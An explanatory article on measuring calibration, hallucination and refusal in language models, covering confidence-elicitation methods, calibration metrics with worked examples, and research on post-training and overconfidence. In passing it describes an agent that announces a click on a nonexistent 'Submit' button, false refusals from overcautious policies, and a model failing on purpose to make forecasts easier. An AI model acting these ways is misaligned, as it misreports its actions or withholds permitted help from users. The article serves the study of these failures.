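# Measuring calibration, hallucination and refusal in AI systems

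## What is being predicted and what is being counted

Evaluators use calibration, hallucination and refusal to judge how far people can rely on an AI system. Calibration concerns the probabilities that a system attaches to its predictions. Hallucination concerns the false or unsupported things it asserts, and refusal concerns the requests it declines because a rule forbids them. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more text. Evaluators quantify each property by giving a system many questions or requests and labelling the replies.

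A single exchange can feed most of these figures. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ask for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, and one of their sample replies is 28.0. Imagine that the evaluator then asks how likely this answer is to be right, and the system gives 90%. (The 90% is invented for the example; the question and both answers are real.)

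The answer of 28.0 lowers accuracy, the share of questions that the system gets right. It counts towards coverage, the share of questions that the system attempts, and on most definitions it also counts as a hallucination, since the system asserted something false. The 90% confidence and the outcome are both used to calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy over groups of similar predictions, and the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The 90% also affects discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In the refusal figures, the answer counts only as a request that broke no rule and that the system did not decline. All of this depends on the grader, which is the person, rule or model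 that compared 28.0 with 24.8 and labelled the answer wrong.

None of this is enough to show that the 90% was a bad estimate. A system that is right on nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence is still wrong on the rest, and this answer may be one of them.

### What a system can predict about itself

The 90% is a state prediction, which is a checkable statement about a system's correctness, behaviour or internal activity, ideally with a probability. A state prediction that a system makes about itself is a self-assessment.

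Correctness is the easiest of these subjects to check, because the evaluator can compare the system's answer with a reference answer. Checking a prediction about behaviour takes more work. If the system gives a 60% chance that it would drop the figure of 28.0 after an objection from the user, the evaluator has to object many times and count how often the system drops it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as a model's ability to form accurate beliefs about its own policy, meaning roughly what it would do in a given situation.

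Predictions about internal activity are the hardest to check. If a system reports that it recalled a figure rather than working it out, someone has to establish by other means what happened inside it. Even a true report may reveal little, because the system can produce it without inspecting its own workings. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to.

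An outside instrument can also predict all of these things, and its calibration is tested in the same way as the model's own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes introspection experiments that compare a model's predictions of its own behaviour with those of a second model trained on records of that behaviour. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) contrasts a model's own reports with decoders that read its internal states directly. A self-assessment that is no more accurate than an outside prediction based on the same records is weak evidence of self-knowledge, though it may still be a useful forecast.

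### Calibration and discrimination

A weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days. If it rains on about seventy of them, the forecasts are calibrated. If it rains on only fifty, the forecaster is overconfident. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) gives the example of a medical model. If it assigns patients a 70% chance of a disease, about 70% of them should have it. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so the weather on a single day can't show whether 70% was the right figure.

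If it rains in a town on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be almost perfectly calibrated over the years, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, uses this kind of forecast, which only repeats the local climate, as its example of a forecast without sharpness, the tendency to predict extreme values. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point about language models in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. A model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Hedging every answer in the same words has the same defect, because the reader can't tell which answers to check.

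A forecaster can also fail in the opposite way, by separating wet days from dry ones perfectly but with badly calibrated numbers, such as 60% before every wet day and 40% before every dry one. Listeners who noticed the pattern could correct for it by reading 60% as certain rain and 40% as certain sun. No such correction helps the forecaster who gives 30% every day. More generally, according to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability, their word for calibration, but it cannot improve resolution, the ability of forecasts to sort cases into groups with different outcomes. Good calibration alone is therefore fairly easy to achieve.

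The choice of questions can also make a system look better than it is. *Forecast verification* gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, a forecast of high quality but little value. Much the same is true of a system that gives 99% confidence on questions it almost never gets wrong.

### The possible outcomes of a question

Calibration measures need only two classes of answer, right and wrong, but a model can also give a partly correct answer, abstain or refuse. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts replies into accurate responses, errors and abstentions. Jackson and colleagues add a class for partly correct answers, and their sample replies to the coke question fill the first four rows below. Their scheme has no class for refusals, so the last row uses an invented reply to the same question from a bank's customer-service assistant.

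| Outcome | What the reply does | Sample reply | Attempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains or matches the reference answer | "24.8" | Yes |
| Partial | Is accurate but at the wrong level of detail | "25" | Yes |
| Wrong | Contradicts the reference answer or differs from it in meaning | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | Yes |
| Abstention | Gives no answer, for want of knowledge or evidence | "I'm not certain of the exact value" | No |
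| Refusal | Declines because an answer would break a rule | "I can only help with questions about your account" | No |

Evaluators disagree about whether a hedged answer is an attempt or an abstention. The grading instructions in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, do not accept a best guess such as "most likely red" as an abstention. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) groups "I am not sure but maybe" answers with outright abstentions, as expressions of uncertainty. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, uses the term "partial abstention" for a reply that disclaims an answer and then suggests one. A workable rule is to count any reply that commits to an answer as an attempt, right or wrong, and to treat the hedge as evidence about confidence.

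### "Does not know" and "will not"

An abstention, where a system declines because it has no basis for an answer, can look identical to a refusal, where it declines because it should not give one. "I can't help with that" might answer a request for the telephone number of someone who does not exist, or for the private number of someone who does. A grader who sees only the reply may be unable to tell which it is. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses this resemblance with pairs of prompts that have nearly the same topic and wording, where one prompt names something fictional or unsupported and the other something real and sensitive. Each prompt also has a control version, with a small edit that makes it a question the system should answer.

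Many evaluations merge the two. Wen and colleagues define abstention as the refusal to answer a query, whether because of the query itself, the limits of the model's knowledge or a conflict with human values. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) adopt this definition in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. Their examples include a question about the release date of *Casino Royale* that does not specify which film, a question about the author of a novel that does not exist, and a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. They use a single grading prompt from *AbstentionBench* (2025) to label the replies to all of these, but report a separate rate for each reason for abstaining.

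They and Son and colleagues are looking for internal mechanisms that the different kinds of declining might share, so it makes sense to study them together. A combined count is harder to interpret, because a system that declines more often after an update may have become more careful about facts or more reluctant to answer questions about locks. Better access to information might remedy a lack of knowledge, but it wouldn't change an overcautious policy.

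The term "abstention" is best kept for cases where a system declines because it does not know or lacks the evidence, and "refusal" for cases where it declines because fulfilling the request would break a constraint, or because the system treats the request as if it would. An abstention does not prove ignorance, however. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which models chose an "Unknown" option on some questions and were then asked the same questions without it. The second time, they answered correctly more often than chance would explain.

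### Four kinds of constraint

A constraint is a rule the system must follow, whether it comes from training, the deployer's instructions or the task. The best-known kind is a safety policy, which requires the system to decline requests such as those for help with a burglary or for another person's private data. The lock-picking tutorial falls under this kind of constraint.

The limits of a deployment are narrower and often have nothing to do with harm. A bank may restrict its assistant to account questions, which rules out a question about coal coke. The grader cannot tell this from the question alone and needs to see the bank's instructions as well as the exchange.

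A system told to answer only from supplied documents can break that rule with a correct answer. If the documents do not give the heating value of coke and the system correctly supplies 24.8 from memory, the answer would count as correct in a measure of accuracy but as a missed refusal in a measure of refusal. A missed refusal is carrying out a request that breaks a constraint. The opposite error, a false refusal, is declining a request that breaks none.

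Some tasks are impossible as specified. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent (a model that acts through software) told to click the "Submit" button on a payment form. The form has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The agent says it will click "Submit" and issues the command anyway. To refuse properly, it would report that no such button exists. Clicking "Confirm Payment" might be what the user wanted, or might send money without permission, so the evaluator has to decide before the test whether to accept it.

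These last two kinds are hard to classify as either abstention or refusal, because a system that declines when it finds nothing in the documents both lacks the evidence and follows a rule. The design of the test item can determine which label applies. If the evaluator wrote the item so that no permissible answer exists, declining is a refusal. If the item breaks no constraint, declining because the system lacks knowledge is an abstention, and declining by citing a rule is a false refusal.

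### What counts as a hallucination

Liu and colleagues call the click on the missing button a hallucination. By their account, researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations unrelated to the source text. In summarisation research, it came to mean any passage that the source does not support, even a true one. Later, people also used it for factual falsehoods in general, and OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements".

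The same output can count as a hallucination under one of these meanings but not another. Suppose a supplied document misprints the heating value of coke as 28.0 instead of 24.8. A summary that repeats 28.0 would be faithful to the document but factually wrong, while one that silently corrects the figure would be accurate but count as a hallucination under the older meaning.

An influential view is that hallucination is mainly a failure of calibration. OpenAI argues that a model that learns from text can be expected to make some errors, because arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. These errors reach the user when the system guesses instead of abstaining, and common tests encourage guessing by scoring both abstentions and wrong answers as zero. Yona and colleagues similarly define hallucinations as confident errors, so a wrong answer with a suitable hedge counts instead as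 a hypothesis for the reader to check.

Kim and colleagues also require a hallucination to be a confident error. Only 35% of the papers they audited, all with "hallucination" in the title, defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. By "confident", Kim and colleagues mean only that the reply expresses no doubt, so an unqualified answer of "28.0" counts even if the system, when asked, gives it a 40% chance of being right. They also propose dividing hallucinations into semantic illusions, which some rewording of the question or change of settings corrects, and confabulations, which persist through all such changes. Other researchers use "confabulation" for all hallucinations, or prefer "fabrication".

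Liu and colleagues argue against the calibration view and define a hallucination as an error in the system's picture of the world that shows in its output. To apply this definition, an evaluator must first specify what counts as true, how much of it the system could see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict. *HalluWorld* (2026) turns the definition into a benchmark. Against the calibration view, Liu and colleagues give the example of another web page, which does have a "Submit" button, but the agent's internal picture omits it. A well-calibrated agent would admit that it was unsure how to proceed, so it would assert nothing false but still fail the task.

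That shows that calibration does not give a system knowledge it lacks. Supporters of the calibration view can accept this, since on their account an agent that admits its uncertainty has not hallucinated. The coke answer is a harder case for them, because a perfectly calibrated system gets one in ten of its 90% answers wrong, and each of those is a falsehood stated with high confidence. Yona and colleagues accept this consequence and call a confident error a hallucination even when the confidence accurately reflects the model's internal state. The rival definition also has a gap, because Liu and colleagues leave a claim such as "probably 28.0" outside their framework unless it comes with a testable number.

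An evaluator can produce a usable figure without settling the dispute. A hallucination rate is the share of outputs that assert something false or unsupported. Readers can interpret it if the evaluator states what the outputs were checked against, how hedged errors were counted, and what the denominator was, since the denominator varies between evaluations.

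## Getting a system to state how likely its answer is to be right

An evaluator can attach a probability to an answer such as 28.0 in at least five ways, and these methods can give quite different figures for the same answer. Much of the groundwork comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could judge their own answers and predict which questions they would get right. The largest model had 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Nearly all the experiments used models trained only to continue text, without the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

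### Five ways to get a figure

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The confidence figure that takes the least computation is the probability of the answer's tokens, which the model has already computed in writing the answer. But the evaluator needs access to these probabilities, and companies often withhold them for commercial models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

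Token probabilities work best on multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues labelled the options with letters, so that each answer was a single token, and their largest models were well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse. Free text is harder because the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" may each get a low probability even if the model almost always names the right man.

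One way around this is to ask the model whether a finished answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues put the question and a proposed answer into a new prompt, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability of "(A)", which they called P(True). The method requires access to token probabilities and one short extra query. P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually near 50% when the prompt had no worked examples, but it was reasonably calibrated with twenty. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less on tasks with long answers, such as writing programs.

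The evaluator can also ask for a probability before the system answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output on the network to predict P(IK) ("I know"), the probability that the model knows the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added the question to the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". This method requires access to the model's weights and a training run, but each prediction then takes little compute.

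P(IK) transferred only partly to new tasks. AUROC measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher P(IK) than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A predictor trained on trivia scored 0.864 on new trivia questions but 0.606 on LAMBADA, a story-completion test. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data raised the LAMBADA score to 0.853. An evaluator without access to the weights can instead ask the model how likely it is to succeed.

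Asking for a number is the simplest method, and it works on any system that accepts text. ffrench-Constant and colleagues end each question by asking for a letter and a probability from 0 to 100, and tell the model that 25 is the right figure for a pure guess among four options. This uses a few extra tokens. Some evaluators instead offer a scale of phrases, such as seven steps from "very low" to "very high", and convert the chosen phrase to a number.

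Finally, the evaluator can ask the same question several times, with settings that let the answers vary, and count how often the same answer comes back. This also needs only text. But ten samples cost ten times as much as one, and in free text a grader has to decide which answers mean the same thing.

| Method | What the figure is a probability of | Access | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens | The model produces exactly these words | Token probabilities | Nothing extra |
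| P(True) | The model labels this answer "True" | Token probabilities | One short query |
| Prediction before answering | An attempt at this question will succeed | Weights, or text if asked in words | A training run, or one short query |
| Stated number | This answer is right, if the prompt asks for that | Text | A few tokens |
| Agreement | Another attempt gives the same answer | Text | One full answer per sample |

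P(IK), agreement across samples and P(True) can differ widely on the same question, as in an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans. A model must name a composite integer (one that is not prime) between 1 and 100. If it picks integers at random, it will succeed about 75% of the time, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75. Agreement across its samples will be around 1%. Once it has picked 51, a model that can factor small numbers should put P(True) close to 100%. All three figures are correct, because they are probabilities of different things. Samples can also agree perfectly on a wrong answer. A system that has learned a wrong heating value for coke, for example, may answer 28.0 ten times out of ten.

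### What post-training does to calibration

The systems evaluators mostly test today differ from those of 2022 in how much post-training they have had. Post-training is the training a developer adds after a model has learned to continue text, to make it follow instructions or solve problems. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, ACL 2026) separates the effect of post-training from that of the chat template, the markup that divides a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's.

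Researchers took six models that anyone can download, each in an original and a post-trained version, and measured the probabilities they gave to the answer letters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The original versions had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.06. The post-trained versions were almost five percentage points more accurate overall but worse calibrated, with an average ECE of about 0.19 without the chat template and 0.22 with it.

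Kadavath and colleagues had seen similar damage to calibration in a model trained on human preferences. They largely restored calibration on three tests by dividing the model's raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities, which made the probabilities less extreme. Post-training had apparently exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information it carried about which answers were likely to be right. They warned that more intensive training might distort calibration in ways that this correction could not repair.

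Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and earns a reward for each one it gets right. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives a reason to expect this to harm calibration. The reward carries no information about how confident the model should be, since a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct answer the model was sure of. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured the effect in Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on competition mathematics. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, its confidence values varied less, and its calibration got worse.

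Other evidence points the other way. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a related four-billion-parameter model with the same kind of right-or-wrong reward, as a baseline for their own method. Its calibration error (a smoothed version of the ECE) fell from 0.330 to 0.223 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 0.450 to 0.301 on the 2025 one. Much of this drop may be due to higher accuracy. Accuracy rose by about 12 and 14 points on the two tests, nearly the same amounts as the error fell, as would happen if the model kept stating the same high confidence but was right more often. That can't be the whole explanation, since discrimination also improved (AUROC rose from 0.787 to 0.877 on the 2024 problems).

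*How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, 2025) found that these two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had significantly lower calibration errors than their predecessors. But more reasoning does not reliably help. ffrench-Constant and colleagues measured Brier scores for GPT-5 of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high.

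*Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence models stated before and after solving a problem. The later estimates were often better. On logic problems, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6's later estimates were worse, with ECE rising from 0.341 to 0.472 and AUROC falling from 0.767 to 0.695. A long chain of reasoning can apparently make a model more confident in a wrong answer.

The most plausible reading of these results is that training that ignores confidence tends to raise it, and calibration error then rises or falls depending on whether accuracy keeps pace. Calibration figures for a model's original version, or for an earlier release, are therefore a poor guide to the calibration of the version on sale.

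Researchers also disagree about which method suits post-trained models best. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Tian and colleagues that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities in such models. In their own experiment, the stated percentage did worse than P(True) for all six post-trained models in chat format, by 0.48 in ECE for the larger Qwen3 model. Their design puts stated percentages at a disadvantage because they asked about each of a question's four options separately, and three of the four are wrong. A model that always says 90% does very badly on such a test, but it would do much better if asked only about the answers it had chosen, provided that most of those were right.

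### Whose answer is it?

The same experiment tested whether confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each MMLU option either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message, keeping the question and answer identical. They then measured confidence with P(True), a percentage, and the seven-step scale of phrases.

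The models were more confident in answers that appeared to be their own. Averaged over the six models, the difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for the stated percentage and 27 for the scale of phrases. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the ECE by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. The paper's headline claim that the trick improves calibration "by up to 26%" refers to the last figure, which is a fall of 0.26 on the ECE's scale from 0 to 1 and applies to only one way of asking. Individual models varied widely. With the scale of phrases, the improvement was 0.436 for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 0.025 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

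The effect also appeared on an open-ended version of MMLU, with no options listed, where the average improvement ranged from 0.063 to 0.181 depending on the method. For GPT-5.2, the only commercial model tested, the average improvement on the original test was between 0.077 and 0.113.

The direction of this bias is a little surprising, since language models are known for agreeing with their users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for that answer. Kadavath and colleagues noted in 2022 that their models had no explicit way to tell their own words from someone else's, but the chat template now provides one.

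Moving the answer to the user's turn is easy and worth trying, but it may help less elsewhere. Only a quarter of the answers in the main test were right, so almost anything that lowered confidence overall would have improved the ECE. The plots of confidence also show no clear general separation between right and wrong answers, regardless of who appeared to have given them. The change could well worsen calibration for a model that is already underconfident, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues found Claude Opus 4.6 to be in all four of their question categories.

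### Are weaker models more overconfident?

In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, Ghosh and Panday (2026) argue that language models show a pattern known from psychology, in which people with little skill tend to overrate themselves. They asked four models 1,500 questions from each of four benchmarks, 24,000 trials in all, and had the models rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

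| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 99.5 | 0.185 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.4% | 86.0 | 0.122 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.9% | 97.9 | 0.272 |
| Kimi K2 | 23.3% | 95.7 | 0.726 |

The weakest model was by far the most overconfident, but the best calibrated was not the most accurate. The comparison with human psychology also seems unnecessary, because any model that always gives 95% confidence will look more overconfident the more often it is wrong. Apart from Claude Haiku 4.5, the models stated almost the same confidence whatever their accuracy, so their ECE was little more than the difference between a fixed number and their accuracy. For Kimi K2, subtracting the accuracy of 23.3% from the confidence of 95.7% gives 72.4 points, almost exactly its ECE. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) found the same flat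 pattern on 10,000 reasoning problems, where most of the confidence figures for five models exceeded 0.90 despite large differences in accuracy.

Some of the data also appear to be faulty. Kimi K2 scored 6.6% on HellaSwag, a test with four options per question, where random guessing would give 25%. A capable model is unlikely to do that badly, and it is more likely that a program misread its replies, so the Kimi K2 results in particular shouldn't carry much weight. The standard deviation of 41.0 that Ghosh and Panday report for Claude Haiku 4.5's confidence cannot be right either, because with a mean of 86 on a scale from 0 to 100 it cannot exceed about 35. They take this figure as a sign that the model adjusts its confidence to the question.

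*ConfidenceBench* gives somewhat better evidence that stronger models are better calibrated, though with exceptions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Within each generation, the larger model had the lower Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test.

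### Figures for models of late 2026

The most recent results still show a good deal of overconfidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026), an audit of question-answering systems, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with a stated confidence between 90 and 100. Its confidence in these answers averaged 98.5, but 83% of them were right. Almost all its answers fell in this band, while Anthropic's Fable 5 spread its confidence ratings more widely.

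The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 very hard academic questions, lists calibration error alongside accuracy. The measure is related to the ECE but gives large gaps more weight. When the test came out in early 2025, errors above 80 points and accuracies below 10% were typical. In late November 2026, the most accurate model got 54.8% right, with an error of 39. The next two got 46.5% and 46.4% right, but had errors of 20 and 51. So even among the strongest models on the list, those with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Sonnet 5.5, a new entry, had an accuracy figure but no calibration error listed.

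### Training a model to state its confidence

If ordinary rewards ignore confidence, a developer can instead have the model state its confidence with each answer and base the reward on both. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method of this kind by Damani and colleagues. Wu and colleagues use a simple version, in which a model that states confidence *p* earns 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one. This equals one point for a right answer, or zero for a wrong one, minus the squared error that the Brier score uses.

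If the model's real chance of being right is *c*, its expected reward is 2*pc* − *p*², which is greatest when the stated probability *p* equals *c*. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60%, but only 0.27 if it states 90%. The highest attainable expected reward is *c*², so being right more often raises it, and failing on purpose to make forecasts easier lowers it.

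Wu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in this way, using only mathematics problems, and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts. Its calibration error fell from 0.821 to 0.459, about the same as the 0.451 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a far larger model. Grok-4 had a lower error of 0.307, although the paper's abstract claims parity with it, and GPT-5's error was much lower still, at 0.098.

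An error of 0.459 is still poor. The small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so its stated confidence must have averaged around 50%. If it had said "6%" every time, it would have had almost perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.055 instead of 0.341. Its discrimination is better evidence that something carried over from mathematics. Its AUROC rose from 0.561 to 0.704, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.556, barely above chance.

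They also tried using the critic's prediction as a confidence figure, rather than asking the model to state one. The critic is a second network that one common form of reinforcement learning trains to predict the reward. Its calibration error was 0.061 on hard mathematics problems, the lowest of all, but 0.665 on SimpleQA. Like P(IK) in 2022, it did well on the kind of task it was trained on and much worse elsewhere, so a developer who relies on such a predictor should test it on the questions that users will ask.

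Even models trained to state their confidence tend to give the same few numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to prevent this by adding a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. For one training method, this raised the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.619 to 0.976 on mathematical tasks, but only from 0.548 to 0.643 on general reasoning.

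### A procedure for stated confidence

For most commercial systems, the only practical way to get a confidence estimate is to ask the system to state one. The number it gives depends heavily on how the evaluator asks, so the following steps are worth the small extra effort.

1. **Fix the wording before the test.** Write down the whole prompt, including whether the request for confidence comes before or after the answer and whose turn the answer appears in, and keep the reasoning effort and sampling settings constant. Ask for the probability that the answer is right. Ghosh and Panday told their models that 0 meant "completely uncertain", which is not a probability: a completely uncertain model still has a 25% chance on a question with four options.

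2. **Test a second wording on the same questions.** Moving the answer into the user's message is a good choice, because its effect can be large. Run each wording more than once, to see how much the figures vary by chance. If the change of wording moves the calibration error by more than that, report both results. Picking the better one afterwards makes the system look better calibrated than it is.

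3. **Record every reply that yields no usable number.** Save the raw text, and count separately the replies that were cut off, gave words instead of a number, went outside the scale or declined to answer. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* lists 14 wrong answers with no numeric confidence, which would vanish from an ordinary calibration plot. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score such replies as a random guess at 25%, because dropping them would flatter models that decline the hardest questions. Their rule has a cost of its own, since most of the missing replies to their questions about the wording of books were refusals on copyright grounds and had nothing to do with confidence. It is safest to calculate the result with and without these replies.

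4. **Check whether the figures cluster at a few round values.** Count how many different numbers the system used and what share of its answers got the most common one. Nearly all the figures from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lay either near 25%, the value that the prompt had suggested for a guess, or between 80% and 100%. If almost every answer gets 95% or more, the calibration error is mostly a restatement of the accuracy.

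## Computing calibration error

Every calibration measure requires a confidence and a grader's verdict of right or wrong for each answer. Most benchmarks already supply both, or come close to doing so. Yet in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) found no calibration figure in the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

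The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. Suppose that a system answers 100 questions and only ever states one of three confidences.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 20 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0 |

The system gets 63 answers right, and its average confidence is 74%.

### Two ways to average the gaps

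To compute the ECE, the evaluator sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, known as bins, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its bin's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × |*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ|

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*ₖ the number in bin *k*, *a*ₖ their accuracy and *c*ₖ their average confidence. Each of the three stated confidence values gets its own bin, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.11.

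The root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and takes the square root at the end:

RMS error = √( Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*a*ₖ − *c*ₖ)² )

For the 100 answers this is √(0.4 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.01) = √0.019, or 0.138. It is higher than the ECE because squaring gives the 20-point gap more weight. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, prefer squared gaps because extremely poor calibration tends to do the most harm.

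Some papers leave out the square root. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, call the squared quantity a form of ECE. The same 100 answers could therefore appear in three papers with calibration errors of 0.11, 0.138 and 0.019. Readers comparing figures need to check which formula each paper used.

In this example the ECE also equals the average confidence minus the accuracy (74% − 63%). That happens whenever no bin is underconfident, and merging bins then doesn't change the ECE.

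### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar for each bin and a diagonal line where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence and points above it mean underconfidence. The system's points are at (95, 75), (70, 60) and (50, 50), so it is most overconfident when its confidence is highest. The ECE can't show this, because a system that was 11 points overconfident at every level would also have an ECE of 0.11, though it would need a different correction.

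The diagram should show how many answers each point represents, because a point representing two answers otherwise looks the same as one representing 40. A histogram of the confidences below the diagram is enough. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) adds a measure of sharpness to the plot, after finding that two methods of correcting confidences were hard to compare on a plot of calibration alone.

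### The Brier score and its three parts

The ECE has a serious loophole. A system that gets 63 of 100 answers right can achieve a perfect ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence of 63%, like the forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every morning.

Proper scoring rules close the loophole. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by stating the true probabilities. The ECE is not proper, as *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, but the Brier score is:

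Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 95% adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The 40 answers at 95% contribute 9.1 in total, and the two groups of 30 contribute 7.5 each. The sum is 24.1, which gives a Brier score of 0.241. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

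Meteorologists split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the squared calibration error, 0.019. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of each bin lies from the overall accuracy *a*, which is 0.63 here:

Resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ / *N*) × (*a*ₖ − *a*)²

This comes to 0.4 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.03² + 0.3 × 0.13², or 0.011, and higher is better. Uncertainty is *a*(1 − *a*) = 0.63 × 0.37, or 0.233. It depends only on how many answers are right, so no change to the confidences can affect it. Together the parts give 0.019 − 0.011 + 0.233 = 0.241. (The split is exact when all the answers in a bin have the same confidence. Otherwise a few small terms are left over.)

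The forecaster who always says 63% has a reliability and a resolution of zero, so its Brier score is 0.233, which is better than the system's. The system's confidence is somewhat informative about which answers are right, since its accuracy falls from 75% to 50% as its confidence falls. But that information lowers its Brier score by only 0.011, while its overconfidence raises the score by 0.019.

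Overconfidence of this kind is easy to correct. If the evaluator replaces the stated 95%, 70% and 50% with 75%, 60% and 50%, the ECE falls to zero and the Brier score to 0.222. However, the evaluator chose these replacements using the same 100 answers on which they are scored. To show that a correction works, the evaluator has to fit it on one set of answers and score it on another.

### The log score

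The log score is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the system gave to what happened. An answer given at 95% confidence scores 0.05 if it is right and 3.00 if it is wrong. The log score is also proper, and lower is again better. The system scores 0.732, worse than the 0.693 of a forecaster who always says 50%, although its Brier score is slightly better than that forecaster's.

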